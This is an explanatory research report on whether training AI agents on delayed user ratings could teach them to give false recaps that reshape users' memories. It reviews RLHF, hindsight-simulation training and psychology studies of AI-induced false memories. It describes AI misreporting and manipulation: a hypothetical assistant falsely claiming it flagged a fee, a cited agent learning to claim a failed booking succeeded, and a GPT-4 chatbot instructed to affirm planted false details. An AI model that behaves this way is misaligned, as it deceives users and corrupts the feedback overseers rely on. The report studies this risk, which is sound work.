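# Would AI agents trained on delayed user ratings learn to distort users' memories of past interactions?

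## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Paid annotators have usually supplied these judgements, but developers are increasingly interested in training on users' own ratings. A user gives an immediate rating at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences, and a delayed rating hours or days later, after seeing the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating this kind of hindsight as a remedy for assistants that please people in the moment but mislead them. But a delay also gives the assistant time to tell the user what happened earlier, while the user's own memory of it fades. The hypothesis is that training on delayed ratings would make assistants more likely to misstate the past in their own favour.

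Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a trip. The assistant finds two fares and books the cheaper one without mentioning its cancellation fee. Three days later it sends her a summary that falsely says "I flagged the fee and you chose the cheaper fare", then asks her for a rating from one to five. If she believes the summary, she will think of the fee as a risk she knowingly took rather than something the assistant failed to mention.

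The summary is a recap, which in this report means any account the agent gives the user of what happened earlier, including work reports and answers to questions like "what did we decide?". The assistant is an outcome-rewarded agent, an AI system whose training reward depends on how things turned out, measured here by the user's later rating.

### How ratings change a model

A language model writes by picking one fragment of text after another according to probabilities determined by its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. If asked ten times to recap the same booking, it will produce ten somewhat different recaps. Reward training uses this variation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a procedure in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and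 lower-rated ones less likely. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to those signals, so user ratings have already served as a reward in a mass-market product.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the core of the update as a short formula:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here s is the conversation so far, a is what the model wrote, and πθ(a | s) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes it. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction in which to shift the parameters to raise the probability of a. Ψ is a single number for how well a turned out. The parameters move along the gradient when Ψ is positive and against it when Ψ is negative.

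Developers usually calculate Ψ against a baseline, so that an output has to beat its rivals to gain ground. In one version that Lambert sets out, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. With invented ratings, the travel example would go like this:

| Recap | Rating | Average of the other two | Ψ | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
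| Admits that the fee went unmentioned | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | Less likely |
| Leaves the fee out | 3 | 3 | 0 | No push either way |
| Claims to have flagged the fee | 4 | 2.5 | +1.5 | More likely |

A real traveller receives only one recap, so comparing recaps would require either ratings from many travellers or a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgements to score new text. Either way, if false recaps earn better ratings on average, training pushes the agent towards writing them.

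The formula has no term for truth, so a recap's accuracy affects the update only through its effect on Ψ. Developers can change this by adding other rewards. OpenAI lists correctness among its signals, and a company could check every recap against the transcript. The hypothesis is about training that has no such check, or in which the rating outweighs it.

This can happen without any plan to deceive. If a model occasionally writes a false recap by accident and it scores well, the next version will write such recaps slightly more often, and the increase continues with each version. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of selection in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a model that safety training had left almost entirely well behaved in most of their test settings, and used a method that finds better-rated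 behaviour through random sampling alone. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, an opinion essay co-written with Anthropic's Claude model, discusses a related worry, that approval training leads chatbots to credit users with ideas the chatbots supplied. Tuor argues that an optimisation process can reshape people's beliefs in whatever direction is rewarded, without any intention to do so. The essay offers no data, but the logic is sound and also applies to recaps.

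A model might come to have something that could fairly be called intent. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of it by having their trained models write out reasoning before replying, and found passages that justified manipulating users for the users' own good. They drew no strong conclusions from this, because earlier work suggests that such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the reply.

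### Three effects that "distorting memory" can cover

In the mildest case, the traveller believes the recap while she picks a rating. She may not remember whether the fee came up, in which case the recap fills a gap. This is easy to imagine, since using a chatbot encourages people to assume that a polished answer is correct, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). A gap in memory is ordinary forgetting, though, and *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* reserves the term "false memory" for errors of commission, in which people remember an event in distorted form or remember one that never happened.

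That would be true of the traveller if, a week later, she told a friend that the assistant had warned her and had an impression of reading the warning. Psychologists have found that misleading information received after an event changes what people report remembering of it, which they call the misinformation effect. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* calls the result a false memory belief, meaning that the person thinks she remembers a detail she actually picked up afterwards. The detail can be true. If the assistant really had mentioned the fee, and an honest recap supplied what she had forgotten, she could still mistake the recap for her own recollection. That would be a failure of source memory, which is memory for where information came from rather than for the information itself.

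The phrase can also refer to the product's records. Many assistants have a memory feature, which stores facts or summaries from past conversations for use in later ones. An entry such as "user knew about the fee and preferred the cheaper fare" could be saved there without the traveller's knowledge. In a study reported by Columbia Journalism Review, the system had created 96 percent of stored memories on its own and 4 percent at a user's explicit instruction.

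In the strict sense, memory is distorted only when what the traveller remembers changes. *Unringing the bell* reports that most coding schemes in false-memory research require people both to recollect the event and to believe it occurred, which excludes those who merely accept a story. By that standard, a traveller who takes the assistant's word for the warning has a false belief, and the database entry is a false record.

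People can also keep a recollection after they stop believing it. The psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him as a child. As an adult he learned that she had made the story up, but he still had the vivid mental image. The transcript should correct the traveller's false belief if she merely accepted it, but if she has formed a memory, some impression of the warning may remain.

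The distinction matters a good deal to her but hardly affects training, because a rating of four enters the formula as a four whether she remembers a warning or just assumes there was one. So if the hypothesis is right, false memories in the strict sense would be a by-product of the pressure to raise ratings, and that pressure could be strong even where few such memories form.

A false record can contribute to both human effects, because later recaps may draw on it and a user who checks it will find the false version confirmed. Some evidence suggests that people accept altered records of their own choices. In an eyewitness experiment reported in *Self-delivered misinformation*, Cochran and colleagues altered participants' identifications of a suspect. Of those who missed the alteration, 54% later changed their pick, and 57% of those changed it in line with the alteration. People seem harder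 to fool about their own lives. When other researchers altered participants' questionnaire answers about their past norm-breaking, participants noticed about 90% of the alterations. People are probably easier to fool about a conversation on fares three days ago than about their history of misconduct, though neither experiment tested anything like such a conversation.

### The conditions that must all hold

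Delayed ratings can train an agent to give false recaps only if four conditions hold at once. In this list, "recollection" means whatever the user takes to have happened, whether she remembers it or only believes it.

1. The rating depends on recollection. If the traveller rates the assistant with the original chat open in front of her, or scores only how pleasant the flight was, a false account of the conversation has nothing to act on.
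2. The recap shifts that recollection. A traveller who clearly remembers her surprise at discovering the fee will not accept that she chose it.
3. The shift raises the rating by more than the risk of being caught lowers it. A user who catches the false line may punish it harder than she would have punished the omission, and a short payoff formula captures the trade-off.
4. Training credits the recap. The rating is one number for a long stretch of activity that includes the search, the booking and the recap. Credit assignment is the way a training method decides which of those outputs the number should strengthen or weaken. The training horizon is the stretch of activity over which one reward can affect what the model learns. If the company attaches the rating to the original booking conversation and trains on that alone, the recap falls outside the horizon and gains nothing.

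The mechanism requires all of these conditions, so strong evidence for one still leaves the question mostly open. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* reports an experiment in which participants watched a video, had different kinds of AI interaction about it, and answered the same questions again a week later. The experiment bears directly on the second condition, but it cannot show whether ratings would have followed the altered memories or whether training on those ratings would have changed the chatbot.

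Delayed ratings also reward good behaviour at the start. An assistant that mentions the fee before booking doesn't need to give a false recap three days later, and doesn't risk being found out. The incentive to misstate what happened should therefore be strongest when the original failure is hard to avoid and easy to explain away.

### Why a false recap is not yet learned distortion

Suppose the traveller checks the transcript and finds that the fee never came up. She has caught a misstatement in the assistant's favour. Learned distortion is misstatement of this kind that reward training has made more frequent. The term does not imply intent. One recap cannot show that such misstatements have become more frequent or that training is the cause.

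Language models produce false accounts for more ordinary reasons. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* compares their errors to confabulation, in which people with severe memory impairment fill gaps with coherent inventions that they typically believe. An assistant that no longer has the full conversation in view might similarly fill the gap with "I flagged the fee", since mentioning a fee is a normal part of booking a fare. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* raises the concern that chatbots drop qualifiers when they summarise. An assistant summarising an earlier conversation could likewise turn a vague remark that some fares carry fees into a claim that it flagged the fee on this one. As of May 2026, Axios reported that grounding answers in documents had made chatbots more accurate but not reliable.

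The direction of the errors is a better clue. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes make the assistant look worse, for example when a recap leaves out a warning the assistant gave. If the errors across a set of recaps nearly always favoured the assistant, that would be suspicious. Even then, the model could have learned this from human writing, or from earlier training on immediate ratings, which can encourage sycophancy (a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy). To show that delayed ratings were the cause, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after training on them, and find that favourable misstatements had become more common than under otherwise identical training without delayed ratings.

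The experiment closest to the travel example is by Williams and colleagues, who compared an assistant's behaviour before and after training. The assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, which the simulated user, played by another language model, could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, the assistant stopped mentioning it and learned, among other tactics, to claim that the booking had gone through. This is an overclaim, a statement by an agent that it did work which its own record shows it did not do, and the comparison is good evidence that training produced it. But the feedback came within a two-turn conversation, which left no time for the user to forget anything. The false statement also hid an event the user had never seen, whereas the traveller's recap misrepresents a conversation she took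 part in.

As of October 2026, no known experiment has trained an agent on delayed ratings, let it send users recaps before they rate, and measured what they then remember. The existing evidence concerns the four conditions separately.

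## Why ratings are collected later, and what the delay changes

The value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. An assistant helps a shopper who needs an 8K television only if the one she buys has 8K resolution. But if the company asks for her rating when the chat ends, she has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and most of what she knows about the televisions came from the assistant. The assistant can get a good rating by steering her to the right television or by making the wrong one sound better than it is.

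Liang and colleagues see this as a basic flaw in training on immediate ratings and a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. They call the resulting behaviour "positive illusion". The assistant invents or exaggerates good features and leaves out or plays down bad ones, so the user is happy when the interaction ends and finds out the truth later.

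The problem matters more because many people act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter such as their health with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice. The advice did not improve their well-being, which a rating at the end of the chat could not have reflected.

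### Foresight and hindsight values

Liang and colleagues make the argument precise by splitting time in two. The user talks to the assistant until time k, then acts on what she has learned for N further steps. What she gets out of those steps is her utility:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, and θ stands for her preferences. The function r measures how valuable that state and action are to her, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

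When the chat ends, U still lies in the future. An immediate rating can only reflect her estimate of it, which Liang and colleagues call the foresight value:

V(foresight) = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(· | z)

Her state of mind at the end of the conversation is z, and b(· | z) is what she believes about the world at that point. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. The E in front averages this utility over the states she considers possible. The assistant's words help form z, which determines b, so the assistant can raise her estimate without improving anything in the world. For example, if it persuades her that a 4K TV has 8K resolution, she averages over worlds in which the TV does have 8K resolution.

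The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with someone else's:

V(hindsight) = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(· | w)

P is the forecast of a world model, a system that predicts what happens next, and w is the information that system has. Developers can keep w separate from the conversation, for instance by leaving it out of the world model's prompt. The formula still includes the user's state of mind z, because she picks a television based on what the assistant told her. But her beliefs no longer affect how good the television is. If the assistant lies about the resolution and she buys the wrong set, the simulated outcome is that she owns the wrong set.

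That is why Liang and colleagues argue that showing outcomes removes the incentive to mislead. They add that the world model need not be accurate, since its mistakes do not depend on what the assistant told the user. Showing outcomes protects honesty more than the quality of recommendations. If the world model consistently overrated one brand, the assistant could still learn to recommend it.

They also prove that seeing more of the outcome helps. If the rater sees N steps of the outcome, ignoring everything after that can shift a comparison between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible values of r. With γ at 0.9 and r between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and under 0.05 when N is 50. The proof assumes that the rater correctly weighs everything she has observed, apart from some random noise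 in her choices, so it doesn't cover a rater who forgets the early steps while she waits for the late ones.

### Tests in simulation and with people

Liang and colleagues used this theory to develop a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows a rater a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. Simulation avoids the practical and ethical difficulties of exposing real people to bad outcomes. The team trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers in an online marketplace, a restaurant guide and a course catalogue. In each conversation, the assistant had a table of prices and eight features for three options. The customer could not see the features and had to ask about them. Some entries were marked as unspecified, which made it possible for the assistant to invent an answer.

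A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome. It read conversations from two rival shops and chose the shop with the better service. These choices produced 10,000 training comparisons per task. In the immediate-feedback version, it chose straight after the conversations. In the main hindsight version, "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. The researchers then scored the customers' true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable item cost $800 scored 0.8.

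In the marketplace task, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, utility reached 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, which supports the researchers' claim that a rough simulation is enough. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks, and hindsight training improved utility there too.

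The researchers then recruited 200 people online and divided them among ten shopping scenarios, with half of the participants using each version of Llama-3-8B. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about that feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and they received replies the model had generated beforehand. Participants then rated the service. Those who had bought an item next learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

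| Measure | Immediate-feedback model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight model. The hindsight model's immediate ratings also correlated with true utility, while the other model's showed no significant correlation. So immediate ratings can be informative when an assistant is honest, but training on them is a poor way to make it honest.

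Partial hindsight can leave a rater unaware of a better option, as a failure case from Liang and colleagues shows. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant's table listed them for both option A, at $950, and option B, at $770. A model trained with partial hindsight told the customer that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. A's racks were adjustable, so the customer could not tell from the outcome that a suitable machine cost $180 less. The researchers acknowledge that training with partial hindsight may still encourage an agent to conceal or misstate prices. They also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater the full set of outcome information, but real customers rarely get that.

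### When the agent itself reports what happened

The dishwasher customer lacked a fact about the alternatives. An agent that recaps a past conversation can also give the user false facts about it, but the RLHS experiments didn't test this. The researchers themselves told buyers whether the item met the requirement, and no one gave participants an account of the conversation before they gave their ratings. Half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes, so the conversation was still fresh. The simulated customer had even less to remember, since the sample prompt that Liang and colleagues print contains both conversations in full.

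The theory also leaves recaps out. After time k, the formulas contain only states of the world and the user's actions. The assistant has finished talking. Once it sends a recap, the assumption that fails is that information about the outcome reaches the rater independently of what the assistant writes. In similar notation, the rating becomes:

R = E[Q(h)], with h drawn from b(· | z′, m)

Here h is a possible history of the conversation and its consequences, and Q(h) is the rating the user would give if she knew that h had happened. z′ is what she remembers and has seen by the time she gives the rating, and m is the recap. This expression has the same form as the foresight value, except that the user's beliefs are about the past instead of the future. The agent again writes part of what those beliefs depend on.

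How much this matters depends on what else the traveller can see. Suppose she asks the assistant to cancel her hotel, and three days later it tells her that the cancellation went through. If she has no other source, the delay hasn't helped, because she is still rating the assistant's claim, as she would have at the end of the chat. But the flight cancellation fee appears on her card statement whatever the assistant writes, so a false recap can affect only whom she holds responsible for it.

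People rating a service usually consider whether it was responsible for the outcome, which a measure of pure utility would ignore. One criterion in the satisfaction scale that Liang and colleagues gave their simulated customers is whether the chatbot provided misleading or incorrect information. To judge that, a customer has to compare what the chatbot said with what turned out to be true. A customer who remembers the outcome perfectly but the conversation badly will get the comparison wrong.

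Seeing the outcome can correct a user's wrong prediction, but it may not correct a wrong memory. A shopper who wrongly expects 8K finds out when she sets up the television. A traveller who wrongly remembers being warned about the fee doesn't discover her mistake by paying it, because the charge is the same whether or not anyone warned her. Someone has to check the transcript to correct her. Liang and colleagues also distinguish misprediction from a problem that other researchers had analysed, in which raters never see everything the AI does. The traveller's case differs from that problem too, because she did see the conversation, though she no longer has it in front of her.

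Even so, delaying the rating may reduce the agent's influence over it. Liang and colleagues expect judgements about outcomes people have already experienced to be "significantly less uncertain (and thus less influenceable)" than predictions. This is convincing for a television that is already in the user's living room, but less so for the wording of a chat she had three days ago. Still, she took part in that chat, whereas a prediction concerns something she has not yet experienced. A delayed rating could therefore be more accurate overall than an immediate one and still reward false recaps.

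Some training methods don't rely on the user's judgement. *Foresight Learning*, the method in *Future-as-Label* (2026), has a model predict whether an event will occur by a given date and computes the reward from how the event was later resolved. The resolver uses information that did not exist when the model made its prediction. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation, so a recap can't influence it. But this method requires an outside record of whether the model did well, and there is no such record of whether a travel assistant treated its customer fairly.

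### How real users' judgements change after they act

There is little field evidence on delayed ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompted people to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and to rate them again when a related email arrived. Over two weeks, eight participants gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of the 71 conversations, and fell for 32 of those. Accuracy ratings fell for 20 and rose for 3. Clarity ratings fell for 29 and never rose. The follow-up screen showed the original reply, so the change must have come from the reader.

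Those figures are weak evidence that immediate ratings are too generous. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = .045), and it would not be after a standard correction for testing five dimensions. The ratings also came from a handful of people, and most of the conversations were about homework. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant had full confidence in ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and passed it on to colleagues, but one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. The participant then checked another source and lowered her opinion of the answer. The correction came from outside the conversation, as it did in the RLHS experiments.

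Participants also had to reconstruct what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what had happened since. BITE helped by showing them the original prompt and response and a summary of their related activity. Some participants found their browsing records useful as memory cues. Showing the original exchange is also a good defence against a false recap. But the need for such help suggests that a company collecting delayed ratings would have good reason to show users a recap. In BITE, a separate Llama model wrote the summaries, and no one used the ratings for training. If the assistant being rated wrote the summaries, users would read its account of events just as they chose a score.

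Users' memories can be wrong even when no agent has tried to influence them, so a late rating is not necessarily fair. Gebreegziabher and colleagues could not rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one had seen it coming. A user with this bias might give a low rating to advice that was reasonable when she received it. An honest recap of what was known at the time could make her rating fairer.

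Time does not always lower people's opinion of a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a multi-session experiment in which participants found a chatbot slightly more useful, and became slightly more willing to take its advice, as the sessions went on. A memory feature made no significant difference to either trend. Participants were making new judgements rather than reconsidering old advice, so these results do not contradict the BITE results. They suggest that ratings fall because of what users discover, not simply because time passes.

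People who act on bad advice do not always discover that it was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief as a result received a higher share of thumbs up than the overall baseline. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.048% showed such signs. These users had come to believe in conspiracies or secret surveillance, among other things, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

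Conversations in which people acted against their own values received far fewer thumbs up than the baseline. In typical cases from the larger sample, users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then wished they had trusted their own judgement. But the researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly result from how the cases were selected.

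Users who adopted false beliefs gave favorable ratings, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether those users kept rating favorably. They also could not tell how the same users would have rated a more accurate reply, and people who click a rating button may not be typical. Still, the false-belief cases are a problem for the idea that acting on advice is enough to correct a rating. The user also has to see from the consequences that the advice was wrong, and hold the assistant responsible. Some users who regretted their messages did blame the assistant, with complaints like "you made me do stupid things". A recap that convinced such a user the message had been her own idea could protect the assistant's rating without hiding the outcome.

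## How a recap can change what a person remembers

A recap can protect the assistant's rating in this way only if it changes what the user believes happened. Psychologists have studied a similar problem for about fifty years in crime witnesses, who see an event once and then hear about it from other people. This work established the misinformation effect.

### How the misinformation effect works

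In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleague John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. Only the verb in the question differed between people, such as "hit", "collided" or "bumped", and the speed estimates varied with it. In a follow-up, people who had been asked about cars that "smashed" were more likely to report a week later that they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

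In later experiments, researchers planted a specific false detail. People watch an event, then answer questions or read an account that contains the detail. A comparison group watches the event but gets neither the questions nor the account. After a pause, both groups answer questions about the original event. The effect is the difference between the groups, since people also make mistakes when nobody misleads them. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026), a review of research on memory and the sense of time, describes remembering as rebuilding an event from stored details, with general knowledge providing the framework. A traveller who knows that booking sites usually mention cancellation fees might therefore remember a warning she never got.

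The false detail is often in a part of the sentence that people have no reason to check. One experiment asked witnesses to a robbery whether there was a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had arrived on foot, but a witness who thinks only about the camera doesn't question the car. A travel assistant could do the same to a user who hadn't been happy with a fee by writing, "Since you were happy to accept the fee last time, shall I look for the same kind of fare?"

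Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. One account is that the new detail replaces the old one, so a witness who saw the robbers walk up and later read about a car can no longer recall them walking. Another is that both memories survive but the newer one comes to mind more easily, in which case a better question might bring the older one back. The third is that the witness makes an error of source memory, remembering that a car was mentioned but believing she saw it in the video when she read about it in a question.

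The accounts suggest different ways to undo the effect of a false recap. If the recap has replaced the traveller's memory, the transcript can show her what was said but can't restore the recollection. If both memories survive, rereading her own messages might revive the original. If she misremembers where the warning came from, it might be enough to tell her that it first appeared in Thursday's summary. All three accounts apply only if she stored something to begin with. If she never noticed whether the fee came up, she has no memory that conflicts with the recap.

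### A chatbot that questions witnesses

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* describes an experiment that Loftus helped to supervise. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long, and then played Pac-Man for the same length of time. The researchers divided them into four groups of 50:

- The control group received no questions before the memory test.
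- The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false details.
- Another group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which did not comment on their answers.
- The last group answered them from a generative chatbot running on GPT-4, which did comment. The researchers had instructed it to affirm answers that agreed with a false detail and to tell people who contradicted the supposed facts that the evidence was against them.

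After another short break, the participants answered 25 questions about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory each time someone answered on the "yes" side of the scale about one of the five false details. A week later, 194 of them took the test again.

| Group | False memories the same day | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
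| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of misleading items, not of people. On the first day, the average person in the generative chatbot group accepted 1.82 of the five false details, which is 36.4%. The researchers sometimes write that 36.4% of users were misled. Flam's Bloomberg column *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it* reports that about a third of the participants who answered misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. That may be true, but an average over five details cannot show how many people accepted any one of them. The average also did not come from a third of the group accepting all five details while the rest accepted none. In that case the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, would have been about 2.4, and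 it was 1.24.

The scripted chatbot produced slightly more false memories than the survey, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The generative chatbot produced significantly more than either, which suggests that its comments mattered more than the chat format. When one participant answered yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot praised the answer, repeated that the robbers had come by car and added that the camera had probably captured it.

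The chatbot also pushed back when one participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. It answered, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have", and added that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. An assistant that answers "what did we decide?" is in a similar position, except that the user has good reason to think it really has records of the conversation.

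### What a week's delay changes

For delayed ratings, the useful comparison is between people who received false information and people who did not, at the time they would give the rating. On the day of the video, the generative chatbot group had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, a gap of 25.6 percentage points. A week later, it had about 1.8 times as many, a gap of 16.4 points.

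The gap shrank because the control group got worse, while the group that had talked to the generative chatbot did not recover. People would eventually have made some of the errors a false recap would plant even without it, so first-day figures exaggerate the recap's advantage over sending nothing.

The first day's memory test may have caused some of the control group's decline, though. In that test, everyone answered questions about the false details, including whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo. People in the control group could have picked up the idea from the test and later confused it with the video. If so, a control group that took only the later test would have made fewer errors, and the gap after a week would have been wider.

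The experiment also differs from a recap in its timing. Participants received the false details minutes after the video, when they could still remember it well. The traveller receives the recap three days after the conversation and perhaps minutes before she gives a rating. She would be comparing a fresh statement with a faded memory, so the recap should be more effective than either column of the table suggests, although the experiment did not test this timing.

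The researchers also report that the generative chatbot made people more confident in their false memories. On the first day, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 3 was 1.02 in that group and 0.475 in the control group. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.684. But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so averages below 1 must include zeros for details people had not accepted. Part of the difference in confidence therefore comes from the difference in the number of false memories. Confidence in true memories hardly differed between the groups, so the misleading questions seem to have affected only the details they targeted.

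### Reading a summary and discussing one

The chatbot in the robbery experiment mostly asked questions, whereas a recap makes statements. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, reports an experiment that is closer to a recap. Each of 180 participants read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, and then did a short unrelated task. After that, one of the five groups received nothing further. Two groups read an AI-written summary of the article, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The other two groups discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summaries and chatbots mixed false points with true ones.

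Participants then answered yes, no or unsure to 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article. Ten of the points had appeared, and five were false. The test measured source memory as well as belief, because a participant who remembered a false point but knew that it came from the summary could still answer correctly.

The misleading summary is the closest available match to a recap, since it is an AI's written account of something the person has already read. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in their abstract that it increased false memories. But *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), an article about the experiment on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that the increase over the control and honest groups was small enough to be due to chance. The misleading chatbot had a clear effect.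 People who talked to it reported the most false memories and the fewest correct ones.

This is weaker support for the hypothesis than the headline result suggests, but it doesn't show that written recaps are harmless. Each group had only 36 people. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and often misses smaller ones. Reward training can pick up much smaller differences because it can use far more ratings. Suppose a false recap persuaded one user in twenty, and those users rated the assistant higher as a result. A laboratory experiment with 36 people per group would probably miss the effect, but a company training on a million ratings might detect it.

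Users of a chat product can also reply to a recap. The traveller might read "I flagged the fee" and reply, "Did you? I don't remember that." The assistant could then repeat the claim and add detail, as the chatbot did with the witness who doubted the tattoo. The results for the misleading summary probably apply more to recaps that users skim, and those for the misleading chatbot more to recaps they question. A user who checks with the assistant instead of the transcript could therefore end up with a less accurate memory than one who barely reads the recap.

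In the robbery experiment, people who talked to the generative chatbot were more confident in their false memories than the control group. But in the article experiment, according to Hedrih, the group that talked to the misleading chatbot was the least confident of those that received a summary or a discussion. The praise in the robbery experiment may explain the difference, though neither study tested this. Hedrih points out that participants took the memory test immediately and had no personal stake in the articles.

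### Independent evidence on chatbots and recall

An MIT Media Lab overview groups these experiments with one on pictures. Two hundred people looked at photographs, then saw them again unedited, edited by AI or turned into AI-generated video. Videos made from edited photographs produced 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited photographs. All three experiments had similar results, but the same circle of researchers ran them. As of October 2026, no other group is known to have directly replicated the robbery experiment.

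In the closest follow-up, *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery, waited 15 minutes and asked them to write a witness statement with GPT's help. Some participants used GPT in its default form, and others used a version that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. The researchers did not tell either version to mislead anyone. An hour later, participants answered questions about the video and about GPT.

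People in the default group who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. In the guided group, how clearly people felt they understood the event corresponded more closely to how much they could recall. The default group also judged the intruder more harshly than the guided group did. Every group used AI, so the study cannot show whether GPT made anyone's memory worse. Some participants asked GPT for details they might have missed, and others used it as a recall coach.

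A chatbot can also help people remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* reports that witnesses who gave a first account to a chatbot were more accurate in a later interview than a control group and invented fewer details. They did about as well as witnesses who gave their first account in person. This suggests that recaps would be safer if the assistant asked the traveller what she remembers about the booking before offering its own version. A company that wanted accurate delayed ratings could require this.

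### Forgetting whose idea it was

Many recaps include claims about who did what. "You chose the cheaper fare" credits the user with a decision, and "I flagged the fee" credits the assistant with a warning. A user can judge such claims only if she remembers where the ideas in a conversation came from.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of memory with 184 people. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, half of them alone and half with a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again half alone and half with the chatbot. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had been their own work or had come with AI support.

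Participants identified the source of the idea correctly 65.8% of the time and the source of the sentence 72.8% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would be correct about 50% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between ways of working, as Zindulka and colleagues' estimates for ideas show.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
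| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Participant with chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |
| Participant | Participant with chatbot | 64.0% |
| Participant with chatbot | Participant with chatbot | 79.3% |

When people had taken an idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves, they did worse than chance at remembering whose idea it was, usually thinking it was their own. They also overestimated how well they were doing, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

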